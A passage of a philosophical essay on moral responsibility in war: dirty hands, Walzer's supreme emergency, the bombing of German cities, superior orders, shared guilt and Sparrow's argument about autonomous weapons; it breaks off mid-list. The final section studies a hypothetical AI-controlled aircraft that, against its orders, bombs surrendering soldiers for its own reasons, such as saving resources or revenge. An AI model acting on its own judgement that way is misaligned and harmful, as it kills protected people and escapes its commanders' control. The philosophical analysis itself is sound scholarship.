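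If an attacker does take enough care, double effect puts him in the position of Augustine's soldier. This is a little hard to accept, because the civilian he killed had the same right to life as one whom a soldier kills deliberately. *Political Violence* (2023) defends a wider view of moral remainders. People who use violence for political ends are often trying to protect a whole moral order, and there is no definite way to weigh that end against the evil of killing. The paper concludes that many cases of political violence will probably leave a moral remainder.

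Uncertainty about the weights might show only that we can't be sure the attack was right. The civilian's right to life seems a better reason to think the attacker still owes something. The civilian did nothing to lose that right, and his relatives could reasonably expect an explanation and some repair from the people who knew he would probably die.

### From the ward boss to supreme emergency

The remaining victim is the civilian killed on purpose. The doctrine of double effect forbids such a killing outright. Walzer allows it in one kind of case, a view he developed from a much less serious example.

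In Walzer's 1973 article, a candidate can win an important election only by making a deal with a dishonest ward boss, a local party organiser who controls a block of votes. In return, the boss wants to decide who gets school construction contracts for the next four years. The candidate doesn't even want to discuss it. Some people support him because they think he would refuse such deals, and he may suspect that he cares more about his career than about the campaign. Walzer thinks the candidate's supporters should hope he overcomes his scruples, and should want him in particular to make the deal because he has them. At the time, Walzer thought politicians were often right to get their hands dirty.

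Coady doubts that dirty hands are so common. He finds many of the usual examples merely disagreeable, as when a prime minister gives a post to a coalition partner although a trusted colleague is better qualified. The deal over the schools is worse, since the public may pay too much for bad buildings, but it is far less serious than torture or murder.

By 2004, as Coady recounts, Walzer had greatly raised the standard and held that dirty hands were permissible only when a community's continued existence was at stake. This rules out the deal with the ward boss. It also seems to rule out torturing the rebel leader, because bombs in several apartment buildings do not threaten the existence of a people.

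The stricter limit comes from the idea of a supreme emergency, which Walzer developed in 1977. The danger must be both imminent and of an unusual and horrifying kind. Military defeat is not enough by itself, since a country may lose a war and give up only some territory or money. Walzer takes Nazism as his standard for such a danger, because he thinks the consequences of its final victory would have been beyond calculation. Even against such a danger, leaders may not attack innocent people while they have other means of fighting and winning.

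The phrase comes from Churchill, who used it in 1939 to argue for mining the waters of neutral Norway to stop German ships from carrying iron ore through them. Walzer agrees that Nazism was dangerous enough but denies that the danger was close yet. The Allied armies had not fought a battle, and the British were hoping for a quick victory. The British laid the mines on 8 April 1940, and Germany, which had known of their plans for months, invaded Norway the next day.

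### The bombing of German cities

In June 1940, British orders still required bomber crews to identify their targets and forbade indiscriminate bombing. In November, after the German raid on Coventry, Bomber Command was told simply to aim at the centre of a city. By early 1942 the orders were to aim at built-up areas, not at targets such as dockyards or aircraft factories. Lord Cherwell, one of Churchill's advisers, recommended bombing working-class districts and thought that bombing could make a third of the German population homeless by 1943. Walzer puts the number of Germans killed by the bombing at about 300,000, most of them civilians.

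Some British officers wanted to treat civilian deaths as a by-product of attacks on military targets, but the bombers were too inaccurate for this to be honest. They could operate effectively only at night, and a 1941 study found that about two-thirds of the planes sent out attacked their target. Only a third of those, or about two in nine overall, dropped their bombs within five miles of it. Walzer remarks that the foreseeable but unintended result was really that a targeted factory would probably survive.

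In *Return from the Wilderness*, an article on the moral responsibility of the head of Bomber Command, Lee finds further evidence in the orders. In 1940 the Air Ministry asked for the first aircraft over a town to start fires and for later ones to bomb the fires, so that the fire services could not put them out. Lee concludes that civilian areas were secondary but intended targets. The attacks therefore fail the third condition of double effect, because burning people's homes was one of the means of disrupting German life and industry.

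Walzer nevertheless thinks the early bombing may have been justified. From the summer of 1940 to the summer of 1942, Hitler's armies were winning everywhere, and Britain could attack Germany only with bombers. Walzer imagines himself in power, having to wager a definite crime, the killing of innocent people, against the immeasurable evil of a Nazi triumph. If he has looked for alternatives and taken the best advice he can find, he must accept the wager. He must also accept that he is killing innocent people, and must not console himself that they are Germans.

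Walzer does not say how likely the bombing was to work, and doubts that anyone could calculate it. This seriously weakens his argument, because a desperate situation doesn't justify killing people unless there is some reason to expect that it will help, and leaders who see no other option are poor judges of that. Walzer says that Churchill was more certain about the bombers than anyone had a right to be.

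Any justification for bombing German cities no longer held by the middle of the war. In July 1942 Churchill wrote that Soviet resistance and the arrival of American forces had opened other ways of winning. Walzer thinks the bombing should have stopped then, but it continued until 1945, and most of the German civilians it killed died after the emergency had ended. Supporters of the later raids argued that they would shorten the war and so save lives. Walzer replies that killing 278,966 civilians, a figure he made up, to avoid an unknown but probably larger number of deaths is a horrendous and "godlike" act. On his account, the leaders who ordered the later raids committed crimes without the justification that dirty hands require.

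### Whose emergency counts

Coady accuses Walzer of conflating two dangers: the massacre of a people and the loss of their way of life. Foreign occupation can take away political freedom and religious expression without killing most of the population, and many communities have adapted to it and even flourished to some extent. It isn't obvious that preventing such an occupation would justify slaughtering civilians. The distinction matters for Britain in 1940 because, Coady thinks, a Nazi victory would probably not have meant genocide for the British.

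If threats to a way of life do count, communities other than states face them too. Walzer was sceptical of terrorists who claimed to have no alternative, but he showed less doubt about governments that said the same. He later allowed that terrorism might be justified in a supreme emergency, though only against genocidal oppression. In 2006 he wrote that attacks by Jewish militants on German civilians in the 1940s might have been excusable if they had been likely to stop the Holocaust, but he thought they were not.

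Coady finds the genocide condition puzzling, since Walzer did not apply it to Britain. Coady argues that, on Walzer's original grounds, Palestinian groups defending what remains of their community's way of life could also claim the exemption if terrorism were likely to succeed. He says he is testing the principle, not judging the conflict.

It is also unclear why political communities should have this privilege when families and individuals do not. Walzer accepts that a person may not kill an innocent bystander to save himself. He suggests that we can live in a world where individuals are sometimes murdered, but that a world where whole peoples are enslaved or massacred is unbearable. Coady answers that a murder can be unbearable to the victim's family, and that a mother trying to keep her children alive in a refugee camp may feel necessity as strongly as any government.

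Walzer could keep most of his argument by limiting it to threats of mass killing and enslavement and applying it to states and other groups alike. This would make it more consistent, but Britain's claim to the exemption in 1940 would depend on the threat a German victory posed to people across Europe, and much less on the threat to the British way of life.

### Arthur Harris and Bomber Command

Arthur Harris ran Bomber Command from February 1942 until the end of the war. He believed that destroying cities could defeat Germany, and he resisted attempts to use his aircraft for anything else. After the war, other well-known commanders received peerages, but Harris did not. He resented this and left England. When Walzer wrote, a plaque in Westminster Abbey named the pilots of Fighter Command who had died, but there was none for the bomber pilots, who had suffered far heavier losses.

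Walzer says that Harris's case "isn't really" one of dirty hands, because the bombing was indefensible once the immediate danger had passed. By Walzer's own dates, however, Harris's first few months in command fall within the emergency. Walzer uses the case anyway because Britain's leaders seem to have thought of it as one of dirty hands. They had regarded the bombing as necessary but preferred not to celebrate it once they no longer needed it.

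Walzer sees some moral value in that decision. Withholding honour was a form of dishonour, which suggested, if only indirectly, that killing civilians had been wrong. But he recognises that the policy was cruel, because it amounted to using soldiers who had few scruples and then disowning them. He would have preferred Churchill to explain the moral wrong done for the country's survival, and to praise the crews' courage while insisting that nobody could be proud of what they had done. Churchill never publicly admitted any wrong, though after Dresden he wrote in an official minute that it was time to review the bombing of cities "simply for the sake of increasing the terror, though under other pretexts".

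Lee argues that Harris became a scapegoat, in the biblical sense of an animal that carries other people's sins into the wilderness. The policy predated his command. In July 1941 the Air Ministry told Bomber Command to attack German transport and civilian morale, and on 14 February 1942, nine days before Harris took over, it made morale the primary object. Lee thinks others were far more culpable than Harris, although his stubbornness and poor political sense made him easy to blame.

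The snub seems to have done more to shift blame for the wrong than to acknowledge it. The people who decided to do the wrong should be the ones to acknowledge it, saying what was done and to whom. But the men who made the policy kept their honours and said nothing to the bereaved in Hamburg or Dresden, while the disgrace fell on a commander and on crews who had followed orders. Harris may have deserved blame for continuing the raids when there were alternatives, but that did not reduce Churchill's share of the blame.

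### Changing the circumstances

A leader who faces a terrible choice can also try to prevent the next one. Coady asks this of anyone who pleads necessity, and he complains that philosophers often describe dirty-hands cases as if the circumstances were fixed. A leader who has inherited an unjust war may have to keep fighting briefly to withdraw without abandoning innocent people, but his plea of necessity is unconvincing unless he is also working to prevent another such war.

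The British bombing shows how demanding this can be. Part of the case for bombing cities was that the crews could not hit anything smaller. A government that honestly regretted this had a reason to improve its navigation equipment quickly and then change its targets. The equipment did improve quickly, and Bomber Command made many attacks on specific military targets, but it also kept bombing cities even though the poor accuracy of 1941 was no longer an excuse.

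Some of the circumstances went back further. Lee describes rules that a commission of jurists drew up at The Hague in 1922 and 1923, which would have limited bombing to military objectives. The leading powers refused to ratify the rules because they thought bombers might be useful to them in a future war. A treaty might not have restrained Hitler, but governments that had kept open the option of bombing cities could not say in 1940 that they had played no part in creating the necessity they claimed.

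### One strike and four civilians

Suppose a commander is defending her country against an invasion. Two enemy soldiers are guarding an ammunition store that supplies the guns shelling a town. If the store survives the night, the guns will kill about forty people. A family of four lives next door to the store.

A pilot can drop a large bomb from high up, which will certainly destroy the store and kill the family of four. Or he can fly low and drop a smaller bomb, which will also destroy the store but has only a one-in-four chance of killing the four civilians. If he flies low, there is a one-in-twenty chance that the enemy will shoot him down and kill him. Flying low therefore reduces expected civilian deaths from four to one and raises expected pilot deaths from zero to 0.05.

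On Walzer's view, the commander does not wrong the two guards. McMahan would agree if the guards are responsible enough for the invasion. If she belonged to the invading army and the guards were defending their own country, he would say that she wrongs them and that the store's military value does not count in favour of killing the family.

The high attack passes the four simple conditions of double effect, since she doesn't want the family dead and forty lives outweigh four. It fails Walzer's requirement of care, because she could spare three people on average by ordering the low attack, at a small risk to the pilot. A utilitarian would also choose the low attack. So if she orders the high one, she commits an ordinary wrong and can't plead dirty hands.

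Suppose she orders the low attack and the family dies anyway. In a different case, she cannot reach the store, but the enemy gunners' commander has his wife and three children in the house, and killing them would make him surrender. Four civilians die in either case, and forty people live.

| View | The family dies in the low attack | She kills the family to force a surrender |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Not guilty | Not guilty, if nothing better would stop the guns |
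| Double effect, with due care | Not guilty, though she should grieve | Guilty of murder |
| Walzer's supreme emergency | Not guilty, if she took enough care | Guilty and unjustified, because forty lives are not a supreme emergency |
| Moral remainder for side-effect deaths | Right, but she still owes the family's relatives something | Guilty, unless she was right to do it, in which case her hands are dirty |

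Walzer would answer the last case differently if the guns were about to enable the massacre of an entire people and she had no other way to stop them. He would then say that she should kill the family and that she would be a murderer for doing it. An absolutist about killing the innocent would still say that she should refuse.

The low attack leaves a smaller problem, which she can do something about. If she had to risk the family because her air force had no more accurate bomb, she should ask for one, and ask why a family was still living beside an ammunition store. If she does neither and another four people die a year later, the same explanation will be much less convincing.

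## What happens to responsibility when one person orders another to kill?

A minister orders a general to bomb homes in a besieged district until the people there leave. The general picks an apartment block and an hour when the residents will be asleep. A pilot drops the bomb, and thirty people die. All three men knew the residents were civilians, and there was no supreme emergency, so the killing was simply a crime.

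Each of the three can blame the others. The minister never saw the building, the general neither made the policy nor flew the aircraft, and the pilot decided only whether to obey. If the no-transfer claim is true, the minister still keeps his responsibility. Orders between people are a hard test of the claim because a general or a pilot can certainly bear responsibility, so if responsibility could ever pass from one party to another, it should be able to pass here.

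The minister chose to attack civilians, the general chose which ones, and the pilot chose to carry out the attack. Schieman points out in *The Soldier's Share* that soldiers often can't weigh the killing they do against the wider aims of a war, and that doing so is their commanders' job. The pilot might have had trouble judging whether a strike on a railway was worth the deaths it would cause, but he didn't need that kind of judgement to see that he shouldn't bomb sleeping families.

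### Superior orders

A soldier who pleads superior orders claims that he isn't responsible for an act because someone entitled to command him ordered it. Courts had rejected this plea before the Second World War. In 1921 a German court convicted two submarine officers who had helped their captain fire on the lifeboats of a hospital ship, the *Llandovery Castle*. The court reasoned that anyone would have known such an order was illegal. The charter of the Nuremberg tribunal, which tried the leading Nazis in 1945 and 1946, stated generally that acting on orders would not free a defendant from responsibility, though the judges could take it into account in sentencing.

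Robert Jackson, the chief American prosecutor at Nuremberg, explained that two defences had together protected practically everyone involved in the greatest crimes. Men in the lower ranks had escaped punishment by citing their orders, and their superiors had escaped it because their orders counted as acts of state. Wilhelm Keitel, who headed the armed forces high command, had signed many criminal orders and said that he was passing on Hitler's. Because Hitler was dead, accepting this plea would have left nobody the judges could hold responsible for those orders. They rejected the plea, refused even to reduce Keitel's sentence, and he was hanged.

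A need to convict someone would be a poor reason to convict Keitel if he were innocent. The moral argument against the plea is that an order cannot create a duty to do just anything. Nagel says in *Ruthlessness in Public Life* that joining an army cannot oblige anyone to obey every order a commanding officer might give. If the pilot had no duty to bomb the apartment block, "I was ordered to" explains why he did it without justifying it.

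An order can still support some other excuse. It may mislead a soldier about what he is attacking, or come with a threat to shoot him if he refuses. The Nuremberg judges said the real test was whether "moral choice was in fact possible". The Rome Statute of 1998, which set up the International Criminal Court, allows a soldier charged with war crimes to plead superior orders only if he was legally obliged to obey the order, he did not know it was unlawful, and it was not plainly unlawful. The statute treats every order to commit genocide or crimes against humanity as plainly unlawful.

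The pilot's guilt does not reduce the minister's. Suppose the minister gives the same order to two pilots. The first has been told that the block is a barracks, and the second knows that families live there. The first pilot may be blameless and the second is guilty of murder, but the minister did the same thing both times, with the same purpose and knowledge. It would be strange if he were less guilty the second time because that pilot was willing to kill families.

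A legal argument supports the opposite view. In *Responsibility and Blame*, the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern discuss an example from the legal theorists H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré. One man throws a lighted cigarette into bracken near a forest, and another man deliberately pours oil on the fire just as it is dying. Hart and Honoré hold that only the second man caused the forest fire. If a free and deliberate act removes the responsibility of whoever acted earlier, the pilot's act might remove the minister's.

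But the smoker never asked anyone to pour the oil, whereas the minister gave the pilot a reason to drop the bomb, and the pilot did what the minister wanted. Hart and Honoré themselves treat giving someone a reason to act as a different kind of connection from starting a fire. The minister carried out his plan through the pilot's choice, so that choice can hardly break the connection between the minister and the result.

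This reply covers only what the minister ordered. If the pilot turns aside on the way home to shoot at people on a road, the minister's responsibility depends on what he should have expected. Schieman describes a case of this kind. While deployed to Iraq, an American private named Steven Green left his post with other soldiers, took part in the rape and murder of a fourteen-year-old girl, Abeer al-Janabi, and killed her parents and her six-year-old sister. Nobody had ordered it. But Green had told a combat stress team four times that he wanted to kill Iraqis. He had also told his battalion commander, and he remained on duty.

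Schieman argues that Green's guilt and his leaders' blame are more or less independent. Their failures do not make Green less of a murderer, and they might have been negligent in keeping him on duty even if he had never killed the family. International law has a separate rule for superiors who fail to prevent or punish crimes. Morally, the leaders remain responsible for their own fault even though Green committed a worse one.

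A minister can hand over a task. If he gives a general the job of checking targets, he no longer has to look at photographs of them himself, but he still has to choose a competent general and act on any sign that the checking has stopped.

Suppose now that the bombing was justified, because nothing else would prevent the massacre of a whole people. On Walzer's account, the minister then has dirty hands. A pilot who knows the facts and agrees to fly presumably does too, since he has the same reason to kill and the same victims. A pilot who has only the minister's word for the emergency is in a worse position, because he would be given much the same order if the bombing were a crime. In either case, the minister's hands are still dirty even though someone else did the flying.

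### What an office changes

People often fail to see ministers this way. Nagel begins by observing that public crimes don't seem to belong fully to the people who commit them, apart from a few monsters such as Hitler and Stalin. Officials appear insulated from their acts, both to themselves and to others. When he wrote, several of the Americans responsible for the Vietnam War held respected positions. Robert McNamara, the former defence secretary, was president of the World Bank. Nagel thought few former anti-war demonstrators would feel more than mildly uncomfortable about meeting him.

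Nagel suspects that officials seem insulated from responsibility for their official acts because of a kind of exchange. We forbid them to use their power to enrich themselves or obtain sexual favours, and we punish them severely if they are caught. An official who keeps these rules seems to have no personal stake in what he does, so his official acts seem impersonal too. Nagel thinks this gets the psychology wrong, because exercising power is one of the most personal things a human being can do, and officials probably enjoy it immensely. It also gets the morality wrong, because the acts are the official's own, whether he plans the destruction of a city or merely fires when told to.

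An office can still change what its holder may do. A poor man who takes a rich man's wallet at gunpoint commits robbery, but a government may tax the rich man and give some of the money to the poor one. Nagel explains the difference by applying morality directly to institutions. Public bodies serve large numbers of people, so they should be more impartial than private individuals and give more weight to results. They also divide moral tasks among themselves. A legislature can concentrate on results partly because courts protect people's rights against it.

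Officials go wrong when they forget that their freedom depends on these other protections. A defence minister's job is legitimate only within limits that rule out massacre, but a minister who thinks only about winning may believe that the job excludes every other consideration. Nagel says that an official who is ordered to take part in a massacre must refuse and, if possible, resist.

Nagel does allow that an institution's defects sometimes "partly absorb" an individual's responsibility, and that this excuse becomes less plausible the more power and independence the person has. The word "absorb" is unfortunate, since it suggests that some guilt has moved from the person to the institution. His point makes better sense as one about ordinary excuses. A junior officer may have seen little of the evidence and had few ways to object, while the minister could have asked for any file and stopped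 the raid with a telephone call.

### Many hands

Most bombing raids involve far more than three people. Analysts study the photographs, lawyers approve the target, planners choose the bomb and ground crews load it. When many officials contribute to a decision in different ways, it is hard to say who is morally responsible for it. Dennis Thompson, an American political theorist, called this the problem of many hands in his 1980 article *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. He rejected the two usual answers, which assign responsibility by rank or to the group as a whole, and argued for judging each person separately.

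In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), Thompson argues that blaming only the organisation either treats all its members as equally guilty or excuses them all, whatever each of them did. He instead asks whether each person's acts or omissions were a cause of the outcome, and whether that person acted in ignorance or under compulsion. Ignorance is no excuse if it was deliberate or negligent. A commander can be responsible for an analyst's mistake without having foreseen which analyst would make it, if anyone competent would have expected mistakes of that kind from analysts working at that speed. An official who says "I had no choice" usually means that he disliked his options, and he is still responsible for the one he took.

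The general might say that if he had refused to choose a building, his deputy would have chosen one. This is often true in large organisations, where people are easy to replace. Thompson answers that the excuse works only if the deputy would be responsible instead, but the deputy could say the same about the next officer in line. If the excuse worked for one of them, it would work for all, and nobody would be responsible for the bombing. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome in the absence of any other sufficient act.

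The excuse that someone else would have done it has some psychological force. Wu and Gerstenberg, in *If not me, then who?*, report that how easily a person could have been replaced affects how responsible others judge them to be. This may explain why the excuse is so popular, but it is not evidence that the excuse is good. A relative of the people in the block could reasonably tell the general that his deputy's willingness to kill them counts against the deputy and does not excuse the general.

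Thompson's causal test works less well for people whose contributions made no difference. If a hundred aircraft set a city on fire, it might have burned just as badly with ninety-nine. The philosopher Christopher Kutz uses the bombing of Dresden to make this point in *Complicity* (2000), and concludes that we should stop looking for each airman's separate effect. On his view, people are accountable for what a group does if they intentionally take part in it, as each airman did in burning the city, even if the result would have been the same without them.

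Kutz's account explains how a navigator or a clerk who typed the target list could share responsibility for deaths that neither could have prevented. It doesn't make the clerk as guilty as the minister. Kutz holds that what a participant owes depends on his part in the act and his relation to the person making the demand, so a survivor might demand an apology from the navigator without wanting him in prison. The account needs to be supplemented by Thompson's, because an analyst who carelessly skips some footage doesn't intend to help kill a family, and Green's leaders shared no plan with him.

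### Why responsibility is not a fixed sum

People who discuss shared responsibility often assume that each death carries a fixed amount of it, to be divided among those involved. On this view, any guilt the pilot bears reduces the minister's, and if there are thirty accomplices, each bears very little.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit attacked a similar way of counting good deeds, which he called the share-of-the-total view. Suppose a hundred miners are trapped, and four people standing on a platform are just heavy enough to raise them in a lift. Anna can join three others on the platform, or she can go elsewhere and save ten people by herself, in which case a fifth rescuer will take her place. If each rescuer's share is a quarter of the lives saved, Anna gets credit for twenty-five by joining and only ten by leaving. On this view she should join, and ten people will die even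 though the miners would have been saved without her.

The view also fails in the other direction. Suppose there is no fifth rescuer, and Anna could save fifty people elsewhere. Her share of the miners' rescue is still twenty-five lives, so on this view she should save the fifty. The hundred miners then die, when she could have helped save them instead.

Parfit thought Anna should ask what difference her choice would make, but he didn't think this settled everything. If two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, neither gunman makes a difference to whether he dies. Parfit answered that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone.

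These examples concern what people should do, so they don't directly refute a fixed-sum view of guilt. But that view has the equally strange result that the minister could reduce his share of the guilt for the thirty deaths by persuading nine colleagues to countersign the order. He would have done just as much as before, and his colleagues would also have done something terrible by signing it.

Philosophers might accept this and still want to compare how much different people contributed. Chockler and Halpern offer a way to do so without dividing up a fixed total. A person's degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before that person's choice became decisive. Someone whose act was not a cause has a degree of 0.

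Suppose three officers each approve a strike, and any one approval is enough. If one officer refuses, the strike still goes ahead. His choice becomes decisive only if both of the others refuse, so *k* is 2 and each officer's degree of responsibility is 1/3. If the rules require all three approvals, any officer can stop the strike by refusing, so *k* is 0 and each officer's degree of responsibility is 1. Under majority rule, one other officer would have to refuse before an officer's choice became decisive, so each officer's degree of responsibility falls between 1/3 and 1.

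| Approvals needed | Other changes needed (*k*) | Each officer's degree | Total for the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 2 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Any two | 1 | 1/2 | 1½ |
| All three | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The same people die and the same officers approve in every row, but the total responsibility varies from 1 to 3. This shows that we can compare people's responsibility precisely without dividing up a fixed amount. It doesn't prove that guilt works the same way, since Chockler and Halpern chose the definition.

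The measure has some empirical support. Chockler (2016) says in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* that it captures, qualitatively, how people allocate responsibility. But the scores shouldn't be read as amounts of guilt, and Chockler and Halpern admit that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for the measure. If any one approval is enough, adding a fourth officer reduces each score from 1/3 to 1/4, and with a hundred officers each score would be 1/100. Chockler and Halpern also use the measure to check computer systems, where low scores can be good because a system in which no part is decisive can survive a failure. It is much less desirable for a killing to go ahead even if any one officer refuses.

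One could argue for the opposite ranking, because each officer did everything needed to send the aircraft when one approval was enough, but supplied only a part when three were needed. The disagreement is over whether contributing to a death means doing enough to cause it or being able to prevent it, and the meaning of "responsible" doesn't determine which is correct.

*Higher-Order Responsibility* uses a stricter test, on which someone is responsible only if they alone could have guaranteed that the harm would not happen. Suppose three officers decide at the same time whether to approve a strike. If all three must approve, they are all responsible, but if one approval is enough, none of them is. When they decide in turn and one approval is enough, the third officer knows that the strike depends on him if the first two refuse. If the first approves, nobody passes the basic test, but he can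 be responsible at a higher order, roughly for leaving a situation in which nobody else could be responsible. The paper proves that when people decide in turn, at least one of them is always responsible at some order.

The stricter test gives the wrong answer about guilt in the simultaneous case. All three officers wanted the strike and approved it, and each would escape guilt only because the others were just as willing. The test is more useful as advice to whoever writes the rules, who can choose a procedure that gives every officer the power to stop a killing.

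Chockler and Halpern's basic measure also leaves out what people knew, so they add a separate measure of blame. It averages a person's degree of responsibility over the situations they thought possible, weighted by how likely they thought each one. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one has live bullets and nobody knows which. That man's degree of responsibility is 1 and the others' is 0, but if each man thinks all ten are equally likely to have the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Suppose instead that an officer approves a strike, expects his two colleagues to approve it too, and thinks it equally likely that one approval is enough or that all three are needed. His degree of responsibility would be 1/3 in the first case and 1 in the second, so his degree of blame is the average, 2/3.

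Chockler and Halpern note that a court may care more about what someone should have known than what he knew. Otherwise, an officer could reduce his blame to nothing by never opening the file. Even with this correction, the measure leaves out what people intended and what else they could have done. If our three officers have the same beliefs about the situation, they get the same score, even if one wants revenge, another sincerely thinks he is saving lives, and the third has a gun to his head. Chockler and Halpern say that Truman was certainly in part responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that we cannot determine from their definitions whether he acted wrongly, because that depends on his alternatives.

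Some consequences of responsibility do have a fixed total, which is probably why the fixed-sum picture is tempting. If two people break a bottle worth $100, its owner should get $100 in total. American courts can nevertheless make one of them pay the full amount if the other has no money, and under a standard legal principle, one wrongdoer's responsibility does not shrink because there was another. Paying the victim reduces the debt that remains, but sending the pilot to prison does not make the minister less of a murderer.

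Thompson thinks a difficulty remains even after we have judged every official separately, because the harm an organisation does may be far greater than all the individual faults put together. But it isn't clear that blame should add up to the size of the harm. A dozen small lapses can kill thirty people even if nobody was more than slightly negligent. Thompson suggests making particular people responsible for finding and repairing defects in the organisation, so that they can be blamed next time if they fail. He criticises the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for choosing not to assign individual blame, because an account that leaves out individual failures makes it hard to tell which faults were the organisation's.

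### Do citizens share the guilt?

If guilt can be shared without being reduced, it may extend beyond the government. In a democracy, the minister holds office because people voted for him, and he bombs the district in their name. The philosopher Martin Hollis argued that officials' authority ultimately comes from the people, so "When their hands get dirty, so do ours". David Archard reached a similar conclusion from the division of labour. He argued that citizens give politicians the job of governing, which carries its own moral permissions and duties, so the citizens who authorise it share the taint. Thompson went further, saying that the politician acts with our consent and on our principles.

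Coady replies, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that giving someone a job does not authorise everything he might do to get it done. A creditor who hires a debt collector has not authorised him to torture the debtor, even if torture is the only way to recover the money. Voters likewise give a government power within limits, some of which they may never have thought to state. Many dirty-handed acts are also illegal or break the promises that got the leader elected. Walzer's politician had campaigned against torture, so it would be odd to say his voters authorised it.

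Defenders of shared guilt could say that the stakes are higher in politics than in debt collection, and that voters know it. Coady answers that very few political decisions are momentous enough to free politicians from limits that bind everyone else. Citizens also disagree about such emergencies. Some think the leader should do wrong, some think he should refuse, and some think the act wouldn't be wrong at all. Coady accepts that people who want their leader to commit the wrong share in his guilt. He even says that if the leader is right to act on their behalf, those who agree with him are complicit and not merely tainted. But he denies that everyone else is implicated just by being a citizen.

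Coady seems right about this, and Kutz's account helps to explain why. A voter who campaigned for a candidate because he promised to bomb the district has joined in the project, even though a single vote almost never decides an election. On Chockler and Halpern's measure, each voter in an election won by 1,001 votes to none has a degree of responsibility of 1/501 for the victory. The voter's influence is small, but the bombing is still part of what she wanted. A neighbour who voted against him and marched against the bombing took no part in it, even if her taxes paid for some of the fuel.

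Shared guilt would also make it harder to justify punishing only the leader. Coady calls it massively hypocritical for citizens who all share the taint to shun the one who acted for them while they enjoy the results. They are hypocritical if they supported the act, but that doesn't make the leader innocent. If the minister's voters are guilty too, the relatives of the people in the apartment block can blame them as well as the minister.

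De Wijze thinks that even citizens who opposed a dirty-handed decision must help make amends to its victims, for example through higher taxes. Coady finds this partly plausible, but he doesn't think we have to call the dissenters guilty. Belonging to a political community can give people a special responsibility to criticise what it does and to repair the damage. The neighbour who marched against the bombing could therefore owe something towards rebuilding the block and supporting the survivors without being guilty.

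## Can a machine that picks its own targets leave a death for which nobody is responsible?

When a minister orders a raid and a pilot flies it, both can be guilty of the deaths, and neither one's guilt reduces the other's. If a machine replaces the pilot and bombs the family it was sent to bomb, the minister is still a murderer. Responsibility is harder to assign when the machine kills people nobody told it to kill.

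In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an aircraft, controlled by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, bombing a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. He stipulates that the machine made no targeting error, had clear orders, and knew what its bombs would do. It also had reasons. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or wanted to frighten the soldiers who were watching, or was avenging other robots that the enemy had destroyed. A human pilot who did this would be charged with war crimes, and Sparrow asks whom we should try when a machine does it.

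### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow starts from the claim that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the people killed in it. He thinks that if nobody accepts responsibility for the decision to kill an enemy, we are treating that enemy like vermin. The dead man's relatives are entitled to know who is responsible and what that person's reasons were. And if armies cannot say who is responsible for war crimes, courts will have nobody to prosecute. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in war and that sometimes there will be nobody to hold responsible. But he objects to weapons that would typically have this result, and thinks it is part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines.

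These reasons support different kinds of responsibility. A woman who wants to know why her brother died is looking for someone answerable, while a court needs someone who is blameworthy or at least liable. Sparrow says he means moral and legal responsibility, but he doesn't distinguish kinds within them. This matters because some people who reply to him find someone answerable without finding anyone to blame.

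Sparrow then considers who might be responsible for bombing the surrendering soldiers. The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But if they warned the army that the system sometimes attacks the wrong targets, whoever deploys it takes on the risk. More importantly, a machine that learns from experience can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow thinks blaming the programmers for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

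Armed forces prefer to say that the commanding officer is responsible, as she would be for artillery. She knows that shells sometimes land off target and accepts that risk when she orders an attack. Sparrow agrees that this answer would work if an autonomous weapon were merely unpredictable. But the aircraft in his example chooses its own targets, and the officer's orders influence its choice without determining it. He concludes that, beyond some level of autonomy, it would be unfair to hold her responsible for what the machine does.

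The last candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow thinks an agent is responsible only if it makes sense to punish or reward it, and that punishment has to make the offender suffer. Docking a robot's wages, locking it up or destroying it would therefore not be punishment unless the robot suffered, and a grieving relative would not be satisfied to hear that it was "suffering" because nobody had oiled its gears. Its suffering would have to be real enough that we would owe it compensation if we punished it by mistake. A machine like that would be a person, and an army would gain nothing morally by sending it to die in a soldier's place. Sparrow believes no machine will ever meet this standard, though he doesn't try to prove it.

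Sparrow compares weapons that pick their own targets with child soldiers. Children make real decisions, so the adults who send them into battle do not fully control them, but they don't understand the morality of their actions well enough to be fully responsible. He expects intelligent weapons to fall into the same grey area. We could still hold the officer who deployed them responsible, but we might be punishing her for something she couldn't control. Using such weapons is therefore unfair either to the people they may kill or to the officer.

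### How autonomous the machine has to be

The machine in Sparrow's argument is far more sophisticated than a guided missile, with internal states that work like beliefs, desires and values, which it revises as it learns. He exempts weapons that only steer themselves or pursue a target without supervision, because they raise no ethical questions that other long-range weapons don't. He is agnostic about whether any machine could be truly autonomous, and he admits that the sense in which such a machine "could" have attacked someone else is somewhat mysterious. He suggests that the difficulty of assigning responsibility is a reason to think fully autonomous machines are further off than some people claim.

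Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, stress that few machines fit the description, because the robot must be able to choose its own ends but unable to feel pleasure or pain. The usual definition of an autonomous weapon requires much less. LOCAAS, an American munition that Sparrow describes, was designed to search 33 square miles for missile launchers and armoured vehicles and attack what it found, which required nothing like a desire for revenge.

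If a weapon of that kind bombed surrendering soldiers, it would probably be because its software couldn't recognise a surrender. Someone decided to use it where soldiers might surrender, and someone decided how much testing was enough. We can ask whether those people were careless, just as we would with any other weapon. So even if Sparrow's argument is sound, it does not cover most of the weapons now called killer robots.

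### What the commander controls

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, accepts for the sake of argument that responsibility requires control, but he denies that the commander lacks it. In his version of the case, she orders a drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, and it mistakes surrendering soldiers for one. Himmelreich says that a commander controls an outcome if there is an order she can give such that:

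- if she gave the order, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations; and
- if she did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

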